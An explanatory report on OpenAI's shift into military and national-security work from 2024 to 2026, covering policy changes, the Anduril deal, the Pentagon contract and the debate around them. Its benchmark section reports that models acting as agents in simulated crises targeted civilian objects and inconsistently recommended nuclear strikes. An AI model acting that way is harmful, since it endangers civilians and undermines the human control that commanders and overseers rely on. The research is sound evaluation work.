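# OpenAI's turn toward military and national-security work, 2024 to 2025

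## What OpenAI changed between January 2024 and June 2025

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to its page *Our structure*. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, summarize and analyze text or write computer code on request. Users must accept the company's usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with the models.

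Until January 2024, OpenAI's policies excluded military work. Over the next year and a half, the company dropped the ban, gave a board seat to a former director of the National Security Agency, partnered with a weapons maker and took a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Defense Department (which has gone by the name Department of War since September 2025). Military work had already divided the technology industry. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Defense Department contract, because they feared the military would use their work for lethal purposes, according to Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). People still argue over whether OpenAI should have taken on military work and what exactly it agreed to.

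### The usage policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited uses that were likely to get people hurt. It listed "military and warfare" among them, along with developing weapons. That day the company published a rewritten policy that omitted "military and warfare". It now told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

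OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The public learned of it on 12 January from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. Screenshots in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* show the page before and after the change. In the revision log at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI described the change in one line, writing that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

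OpenAI's old rules banned all military work, which the company classed as dangerous whatever the task, while the January 2024 rules look at whether a use hurts someone or involves a weapon. On the plainest reading, the old wording barred an army from using a chatbot to summarize its supply contracts. Nothing in the new wording prohibits this, since a summary injures nobody and isn't part of a weapon. Tasks closer to combat are harder to classify. If an officer asks a model to condense intelligence reports and then uses the result to choose a target, it is unclear under the January 2024 text whether that counts as harming others.

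The Intercept asked OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, whether the ban on harm covered all military use, and he declined to say. He did confirm that the military, like everyone else, still could not use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. Felix at first described the rewrite as a simplification. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national-security projects, including a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

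It is uncertain how much the old ban had restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up their paperwork. Microsoft, which had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was a major defense contractor. The rewrite removed an explicit public ban, but The Intercept called the practical consequences unclear.

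OpenAI has revised the policies three times since, and the current version took effect on 20 November 2026. Its weapons rule is longer than the January 2024 one. Customers may not use the models for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and OpenAI specifies that this covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. Under a separate entry on national security, customers may not use the models for national-security, law-enforcement or intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval, or automate high-stakes actions in those areas without human review.

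OpenAI may also grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" in the policies, and it gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. An exception may require written terms, and it holds only for the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has approved. Every customer in these fields must still preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. They must also respect the prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight in OpenAI's separate Principles for National Security Partnerships. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it is prepared to waive. Which ones bind a given military customer depends on that customer's agreement with OpenAI, so readers cannot work it out from the public policies alone.

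### A former NSA director joins the board

On 13 June 2024, five months after the rewrite, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board of directors. Until February of that year, he had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) credited him with a pivotal role in creating Cyber Command and noted that he was its longest-serving leader.

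OpenAI presented this as a cybersecurity appointment. Nakasone's first task was to join the board's Safety and Security Committee, which at that time advised the other directors on the most important safety and security questions across the company's work. The announcement emphasized the need to protect the supercomputers that train OpenAI's models, the data customers entrust to the company, and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). OpenAI also expected Nakasone to advise on how AI could help detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention sales to the armed forces.

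The seat has become more important since then. In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit) controlled by the foundation. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation but, according to OpenAI, governs safety and security practices across the whole organization. It can require the company to fix a model before releasing it, or to delay the release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

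Nakasone still appears to serve on both the board and the committee, where Inside Philanthropy listed him on 23 June 2026. A month later OpenAI named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier, to advise on national security. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described Nakasone's appointment as an earlier instance of the same trend and did not say he had left.

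Two smaller steps followed in 2024. According to a Forbes report that Lazzaro cited, OpenAI partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private firms quickly and with little paperwork, in the hope of winning Defense Department work. In October, OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer. He had held the same post at Palantir, a data-analysis company with extensive military contracts.

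### The Anduril partnership

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril Industries announced a "strategic partnership", OpenAI's first public commitment to a weapons system. Anduril makes military drones, interceptors that bring down other drones, and towers and other sensors that detect intruders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push yet into the defense sector.

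The product was a counter-drone system, officially a "counter-unmanned aircraft system", which combines sensors, software and weapons. When radar, cameras or radio receivers detect something in the air, an operator, helped by software, has to judge whether it is a bird, a friendly aircraft or an attacker. If it is an attacker, the operator has to jam it, catch it or shoot it down. The operator may have only seconds, and several objects may arrive at once. Anduril handles the coordination with Lattice, a software platform that merges the feeds of many sensors into a single picture and lets an operator direct the machines connected to it.

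Anduril wrote in a release, which ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, that the two companies would explore how OpenAI's models could quickly pull together time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on human operators and improve their situational awareness. The aim was to improve counter-drone systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to" potentially lethal threats in real time.

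The training data would come from Anduril, which described its library of records on drone threats and counter-drone operations as industry-leading. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* and Bloomberg Law both reported the arrangement in the same terms. A general-purpose language model is trained mainly on public text, which includes little about how drone attacks appear on military sensors. Further training on Anduril's records would adapt OpenAI's models to this one job, so OpenAI was agreeing to help develop a military product, which goes further than selling the Pentagon the same chatbot that everyone else could buy.

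In the release, Anduril gave no price or timetable and named no specific military customer, stating only an aim to serve the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It promised "robust oversight" and protocols that would emphasize trust and accountability, but did not describe them. It included older crewed aircraft as well as drones in the threat, though the joint work was to focus on counter-drone systems. Most importantly, the companies did not specify how large a role the models would play in the last stage, the response. Their description would fit both software that ranks objects on a screen for an operator and software that recommends when to fire.

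Both companies justified the partnership as a way to protect American and allied troops and as part of a race with China. Axios noted that another leading AI developer, Anthropic, had already partnered with Palantir in November to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies.

### OpenAI for Government and the Pentagon contract

The Anduril deal put OpenAI's models into another company's product. Six months later OpenAI contracted with the Pentagon directly. On 16 June 2025 it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing public-sector work under one name, including ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot for government agencies, and collaborations with NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Treasury, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the national laboratories. These laboratories included Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which look after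 the US nuclear arsenal. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its launch statement that it was deploying models at these three to speed up research and "bolster national security readiness".

Federal, state and local agencies could get OpenAI's most capable models in secure computing environments, along with hands-on support and advance information about upcoming releases. The offer also included "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". OpenAI gave no details of these models, but the offer shows that by mid-2025 the company was willing to build non-public versions of its models for security agencies.

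The first new partner under the program was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon created this office in 2022 by merging several earlier AI efforts into a central hub for the armed services, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. The CDAO (2025) describes its mission as speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield".

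The Department of Defense published the terms in its daily list of awards, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The contract is with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and is an "other transaction agreement" for prototypes. Congress allows the department to use such agreements outside the normal procurement rules, mainly to try out new technology with companies that do not usually work for it. They are quicker to conclude than ordinary contracts, and the government discloses less about them. OpenAI was to develop prototypes of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of the work was to take place in and around Washington, and it was expected to finish in July 2026. The department did not publish how many offers it received, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, lists the agreement as competed.

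The $200 million reported in most headlines is the agreement's ceiling, the most that the government can pay under it. At the time of the award, the Pentagon obligated, or actually committed, $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling. It could spend up to $198,000,002 more if it was satisfied with the work, but OpenAI had no claim to that money at signing. OpenAI used the word "ceiling", while the Pentagon's notice used the phrase "a value of $200,000,000", which is easier to misread.

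Breaking Defense saw the planned finish after only about a year as a good sign for the company, because many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their totals over several years, in some cases a decade, and guarantee only a small part of the money. But this agreement also guaranteed only a small part, and the contrast looks weaker still in light of later records. By the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov, total obligations were still about $2.0 million, and the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. The entry covers only what the department had reported by then. Even the full $200 million would have been only about 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025.

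The two parties described the work differently. OpenAI wrote that it would help the department find out how frontier AI could "transform its administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, the analysis of data on programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon wrote in its notice that the company would address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". In Pentagon usage, "enterprise" covers office functions such as health care, purchasing and personnel, and "warfighting" covers combat and its direct support. OpenAI's first two examples are enterprise work. Cyber defense could be either, since the same techniques protect a payroll system and a command network. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because a company may choose which parts of a contract to advertise, but someone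 who read only OpenAI's statement would not have learned that the contract extended to warfighting.

In the following weeks, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the project would "prototype agentic workflows", in which an AI system carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision. Breaking Defense took this to mean mundane jobs that people had done until then. On 14 July the CDAO announced that Anthropic, Google and xAI had received awards with the same $200 million ceiling, so OpenAI's contract was the first of four. Doug Matty, the head of the office, said the technology would serve "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems.

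OpenAI stated in June that every use under the contract had to be consistent with its usage policies. One of its officials told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. This ban, which had survived the January 2024 rewrite, was the main restriction the company cited publicly when it began working for the Pentagon. Neither party released the agreement with the announcement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) made some of the contract documents public, but only after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act.

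## The case for working with the military

OpenAI's stated reasons for military work changed as the work moved closer to combat. In January 2024 its executives talked about software security and suicide prevention. By July 2026 the company was setting out the conditions under which its models could help with targeting.

### A ban that covered too much

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, defended the rewritten rules at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024. In remarks carried by NBC San Diego, she said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out work that fitted OpenAI's aims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) reported her two examples. OpenAI was helping DARPA with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and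 repair flaws in open-source software, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

Much critical infrastructure runs on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. Repairing that software protects civilians at least as much as soldiers, but DARPA is a Pentagon agency, so someone reading the old policy literally might have turned the work down. The veterans' project was also ambiguous, because veterans have left the armed forces and it is hard to say whether helping them counts as "military" work. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Verdict that it "was not clear" whether the previous policy allowed such uses.

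Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's government partnerships, gave similar examples on a panel held a month after the Pentagon contract. She proposed starting with the military health system and research on traumatic brain injury, according to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). She also thought AI could help the Pentagon pass a financial audit.

Mulligan's most surprising example involved nuclear weapons. OpenAI had placed its model weights on a classified government supercomputer, the first time it had deployed them outside its own infrastructure. The government must certify every year that its nuclear stockpile still works, which Mulligan said was getting harder. She hoped better scientific modeling would let the United States keep doing this without test explosions. A ban on military work would probably have excluded this project, even though its purpose,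 as she described it, was to help the country continue to refrain from nuclear testing.

The clarity argument depends on OpenAI's ability to separate harmless military work from harmful work now that the simple ban is gone. It also covers only specific kinds of work, such as software repair and health care, so someone could accept it in full and still oppose any OpenAI role in a weapons system.

### Democracies should lead

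Clarity explains why OpenAI would permit military work, but the company justified seeking that work by pointing to competition between democracies and authoritarian states. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, quoted at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024). Altman thought the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies, with widely shared benefits, or AI that authoritarian governments used to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He warned that if such governments took the lead, they could force companies to hand over user data and could develop new cyberweapons.

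Altman called for better security, more data centers and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms, none of which required OpenAI to work for the armed forces.

The company made that connection on 24 October 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published a statement on its approach to national security. Democracies should keep the lead in AI, it argued, and countries that share democratic values should learn how AI can "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". It listed four values to guide the work:

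- **Democratic values:** AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and spread its benefits widely.
- **Safety:** AI should protect people from harm and reduce risks.
- **Responsibility:** AI should serve the common good, and nobody should use it to infringe basic rights.
- **Accountability:** government uses in particular should come under oversight, with clear guidelines.

OpenAI's Product Policy and National Security teams would lead a formal review of each proposed use, checking it against both the usage policies and these values. A project could therefore fail the review without breaking a written rule. How much protection this offers depends on whether the reviewers are free to turn down a valuable customer.

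Staff at the US Agency for International Development were already using ChatGPT to reduce paperwork, and OpenAI had a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos. For future work, the company suggested scientific research, logistics, translation, summarization, and efforts to "study and mitigate civilian harm". Only the last directly concerns how wars are fought. An army that understands how its past strikes killed civilians has a better chance of avoiding such deaths.

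OpenAI published the statement on the same day as a White House memorandum, which it welcomed as "an important step forward". In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) observed that the private sector held much of the computing power and expertise behind modern AI. He wrote that unless the government worked with industry to put AI to use, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", which would also weaken human rights and democratic norms abroad. This gave OpenAI's argument official support, since by Biden's reasoning the government could not keep its lead without companies like OpenAI.

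The two documents differed over how far military use should go. Biden assumed that the armed forces would use AI in operations and wanted them to do so within "a responsible human chain of command and control". He ordered a framework listing prohibited activities and requiring testing, training and monitoring for high-impact ones. OpenAI still banned the use of its technology to cause harm or develop weapons, so it offered to support only part of what Biden had in mind.

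Mulligan later emphasized adopting AI over inventing it. In UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she said trust in AI was about 30 percent in the United States and above 70 percent in China. She warned that democracies could build the best systems and still lose because they were slow to use them. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, agreed with her on the Aspen panel, saying that a country with the most advanced models could still face a "strategic surprise" if it did not adopt them fast enough.

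This argument justifies a particular contract only if the contract adds to the country's lead and the armed forces that use the models remain under democratic control. OpenAI acknowledged the second condition in its 2026 principles, writing that putting powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power and threatening checks and balances.

### Protecting soldiers and protecting the models

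The Anduril partnership let OpenAI point to specific people its technology might save. Military Times (2024) noted in its report on the deal that weaponized drones had endangered American and allied forces in the Middle East and Ukraine. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had found that attacks on Red Sea shipping by Iran-backed groups affected 65 countries and 29 large energy and shipping firms. The Pentagon was already trying to get counter-drone technology to its forces faster through Replicator, a program meant to bypass its slow purchasing system.

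Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the company's partnership with OpenAI would address urgent gaps in air defense and help operators make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". His statement appeared in the companies' announcement, which Soldier Systems reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*.

The moral case is simpler here than for most weapons because the other side has launched the attack and a drone has no crew to kill. An operator who identifies a drone too late may lose soldiers, and one who fires too early may hit a friendly aircraft. Better identification could prevent both mistakes. The argument holds as long as the models improve identification and the military uses the system for defense. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discussed the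 deal that month in a Washington Post op-ed, *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

OpenAI also had its own technology to protect, and it publicly gave this as its reason for appointing Nakasone. Someone who stole a model's weights would get the results of very expensive training almost for free, and could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Biden treated this as a national-security problem. He wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI and use it for their own purposes, through methods including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. Nakasone's experience was directly relevant to defending against cyber espionage.

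Nakasone's appointment supports the argument about democratic leadership, because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy it. But OpenAI could have taken his advice on security without selling anything to the Pentagon or lifting its ban on military work.

### If careful companies stay out

The Pentagon can buy AI elsewhere if OpenAI refuses to supply it, so defenders of OpenAI's military work can argue that abstaining would leave the armed forces with AI from less careful companies. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, won its own Pentagon award in July 2025.

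Before OpenAI put ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform in February 2026, some employees felt it was important to take part so as not to give an advantage to Grok, xAI's model, according to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. His account rests on one person familiar with the discussions, and he does not say whether the employees were worried about safety, market share or both. He also reports that xAI and Google had removed some restrictions from their models for the Pentagon, while OpenAI offered the standard ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, which gives some support to the idea that the employees were worried about safety.

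"Part of doing it safely and responsibly means we have to partner with government," Mulligan told a conference in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Pentagon normally decides in private what it needs and then asks industry to supply it. At Aspen, Mulligan said that with the new AI contracts, officials had admitted they did not yet know what they needed and wanted to work it out with the companies. A supplier involved that early can steer the Pentagon away from tasks the models do badly. When the moderator asked about the battlefield, Mulligan answered, "I would advise that we not start there", because the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them in war.

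Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security advisor in the Biden administration and the NSA's first chief risk officer, made a similar case from outside the company. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she wrote about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its models, but her reasoning also applies to OpenAI. She argued that AI companies do not see classified intelligence on threats or understand principles such as proportionality in the laws of war, while the government has less technical understanding of how models fail, for instance through sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers to please the user. She therefore wanted a "deep technical and operational partnership", and thought AI could make targeting more precise and reduce unintended damage.

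Neuberger did not want companies to impose limits beyond the law, since they have "zero accountability for protecting the nation". She thought a company that finds the law inadequate should try to persuade Congress to change it. But because legislation trails technology, she wrote, military officials must ask whether a use is wise as well as lawful, and must disclose enough for an informed citizen to judge.

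A careful company's involvement does some good only if its advice or safeguards survive once the military starts using its models. If the company drops its conditions to keep the contract, the military gets much the same product it would have bought elsewhere.

### From the 2024 statement to the 2026 principles

OpenAI has since moved closer to Neuberger's view of who should set the limits. In the 2024 statement, it wanted American companies and the government to "take the lead on setting norms" for AI in national security. In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, published on 8 July 2026, it wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". OpenAI announced the principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which also supported legislation on domestic surveillance,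 autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. David Kris, an outside national-security expert, helped run the drafting process, and OpenAI held listening sessions with staff. The principles apply to both its existing Pentagon work and new projects.

The clearest omission from OpenAI's principles is the 2024 sentence that barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, although its usage policies still contain a weapons rule. Protecting soldiers from drones remains a reason for military work, but that work is no longer limited to defense, because the principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. OpenAI says the same capability can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, so the distinction makes a poor dividing line.

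OpenAI's restrictions on surveillance have also narrowed. In January 2024 a spokesperson said the policy did not allow the tools to be used "for communications surveillance", with no exception for foreign targets. The 2026 principles prohibit *mass domestic* surveillance, which OpenAI defines to include unauthorized or unconstrained monitoring of people within a government's jurisdiction and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The principles do not exclude intelligence operations as a category.

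Human control is now one of the main conditions, though the 2024 statement did not mention it and OpenAI approached it gradually. At Aspen in 2025, Mulligan said the company was not removing humans from critical decisions "right now" and would have to test its policy lines as models improved. In April 2026 its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, described uses ranging from easier paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). She wanted analysts and service members trained to keep applying their own judgment. Two months later, in a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) described the human-review rule in its usage policies as long-standing.

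The July principles require such judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", because a human reviewer may defer to the machine, have too little time to check it or fail to understand it. A person need not approve every action, but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints under which a system operates. For example, a commander might authorize a system to stop small drones over one base for one hour, and the system could then engage each drone without further approval. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate substantial parts of it must face "heightened scrutiny".

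The principles set firmer terms than the 2024 statement for what happens after a contract begins. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from them, and it wants high-risk systems designed so that government oversight officials can inspect their use. It plans to build up "case law" as it applies the principles to particular projects. It promises to share these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles.

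In August 2026 OpenAI offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that small teams using paper-era methods cannot review systems that operate at machine speed. The company also planned to test tools that would let authorized reviewers reconstruct how AI had contributed to a decision, while the oversight bodies kept control of the evidence and findings. Oversight matters more to OpenAI's case now than it did in 2024, because the company now leaves some decisions about force and surveillance to elected governments, where it once had a ban.

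## The case against, and how OpenAI answered

OpenAI defended its new rules as clearer than the old ones, but the experts The Intercept consulted in January 2024 thought the new ones were vaguer. One of them doubted that language models should be used in war at all. Later that year, Edward Snowden attacked Nakasone's appointment, and some OpenAI staff questioned the Anduril deal.

### Vague wording and a legal test

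Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought OpenAI had replaced a safety rule with a legal one. She said the old text clearly disallowed weapons development and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do, including developing many weapons, is lawful, so a customer can obey the law and still do things a safety engineer would consider dangerous. Khlaaf had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, and she said the company was "well aware" of that risk.

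Her description fits only part of the rewrite. OpenAI still forbade customers to develop or use weapons, even lawful ones, a limit based on harm rather than legality. The law matters more in the rule on computer security, which barred "unauthorized activities" that violate the security of a system. A military hacker acting on lawful orders could argue that the government had authorized the operation.

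Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in "the targeting of civilians in Gaza". A ban on harm is harder to enforce than a ban on military customers, because the company has to know what a customer does with a model's output and not only who the customer is. An army may well keep that use secret.

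Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, focused on the word "weapons". She suspected that OpenAI had left itself room to support military operations as long as its models did not help develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming not to work on weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system of people and machines that includes command and control. In her view, software that finds a missile's target, passes on its position or gives the order to fire is part of the weapon.

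The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which directly aids US combat operations, had already speculated openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. By Suchman's reasoning, an analyst's report might well be part of a weapon. But it is unclear where her argument stops, because an army also needs payroll and food to fight. The argument is most persuasive for software close to the decision to fire. Eleven months later, OpenAI agreed to help build that kind of software with Anduril.

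OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, replied that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, now that everyday users were building their own chatbots with its tools. "Don't harm others", he said, was "broad yet easily grasped". Such a rule is sensible for the general public, but it doesn't specify which military tasks are acceptable. Felix refused to say whether it covered all military use, which left the charge of vagueness largely unanswered.

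### Are language models reliable enough for war?

Khlaaf also objected to the technology itself. She expected the use of language models in war to make operations less precise and kill more civilians, because the models sometimes make up facts, are biased and have an "overall lack of accuracy". Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had also raised doubts in November 2023, saying most current offerings were not yet "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles".

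Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, still holds this view. In a written statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies, she said generative AI is often about 50 percent accurate and argued that it performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, which are constant in war. She gave a range of 30 to 60 percent in an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She did not tie either figure to a particular task, and accuracy varies too much between tasks for one number to mean much.

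The objection has weakened since 2024, though less than the best test scores suggest. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, US rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question describes a planned attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks for the correct legal limit from three options. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 95.4 percent, level with the best model in the test. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the generation Khlaaf was criticizing in 2024, already averaged 89.6 percent. The test probably doesn't measure most of what worried her, since she was talking about how operations would turn out, not whether a model could recognize a rule.

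Simulations come closer to her concern. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two other models as agents in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. All three targeted civilian objects, breaching the legal principle of distinction, including GPT-4o, which could pick the right rule in a quiz. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

Newer models do better, but still make serious mistakes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Each model proposed a course of action, and three language models graded the proposals against checklists written by military law experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro complied with the law at 88.5 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92 percent. Both were among the three graders,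 which may have raised their scores.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.91 for decision quality in open country, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.74 in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate decisions. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the legal violations and attacks on protected sites another 27 percent. Li and colleagues attributed most violations to a failure to identify that a constraint applied. Small models that can run on a laptop did far worse, complying less than 40 percent of the time, and compressing them to save memory lowered their scores further. An army that needs AI without a connection to a data center may have to rely on such models.

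A model can also be unreliable by giving different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of its prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the answer options each time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs on only 47 percent of the prompts about escalation in a crisis. On 21 percent of those prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human scores, so it cannot show that officials would be steadier. Still, advice that may change when someone asks again is hard to rely on. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found that safety training seemed to set thresholds for escalation rather than absolute limits.

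The best evidence on the other side comes from the US Air Force, which tested AI planning tools against human staff in 2025. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that in one trial the software matched human accuracy and produced recommendations in under ten seconds. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in a later trial 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48 percent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. These results undercut any claim that AI in general is too unreliable for military planning, but they are weaker evidence about OpenAI's models. Software teams had built custom planning tools for the earlier trial in two weeks (Breaking Defense, 2025), and a good result from a specialized planner does not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot.

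OpenAI accepted part of the objection. Mulligan advised against starting on the battlefield, and the 2026 principles include a rule on human judgment. Khlaaf doubts that human review will catch enough errors, because people under the time pressure of war will tend to approve a machine's recommendations unchecked, a habit researchers call automation bias. She cited an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic, in which a model confused "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list. Her example also gives some support to human review, because someone caught the mistake.

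Nobody outside the armed forces can say how often such mistakes get through, and the armed forces may not know either. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, and The Independent asked the US military about a February 2024 airstrike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A top US official had said at the time that AI had helped with targeting. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, but a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without records of which strikes used AI, neither Khlaaf nor OpenAI can test their predictions against what happens in the field.

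### The staff dispute over Anduril

On 4 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril, employees asked on internal forums how the company would keep its technology from being used against aircraft with people on board, or for other military purposes. The Washington Post obtained the messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarized the Post's report. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Some staff supported the partnership.

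The question about crewed aircraft was fair, since Anduril had listed them among the threats in its own release. A model trained to sort objects in the sky and judge which are hostile would also be of some use against planes. Any limit would therefore have to come from the contract or from controls on the finished system, and the companies had published neither.

OpenAI's leaders answered that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. They described the purpose of the work but did not explain what would keep Anduril or the military from going beyond it. The Decoder pointed out that Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. OpenAI abandoned the distinction between defensive and offensive work in its 2026 principles.

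The leaders also repeated the company's argument about democracies and added that authoritarian states would pursue military AI whatever OpenAI did. Altman said the company was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe". Some employees replied that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

That reply weakens the leaders' argument but does not defeat it. Authoritarian rivals may well build military AI anyway, and American troops still need protection from drones. But if Washington passes a system on to an authoritarian ally, OpenAI's technology could strengthen the kind of government it was supposed to hold back. The companies had not said which allies they meant to protect. To answer the employees, OpenAI would have needed some say over exports, or at least a promise from its partner about them.

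The Decoder's account shows that OpenAI's staff were divided, but it gives no numbers for either side and does not explain why some approved. The disagreement returned in 2026, when 96 employees signed an open letter about the Pentagon's demands, according to Gizmodo.

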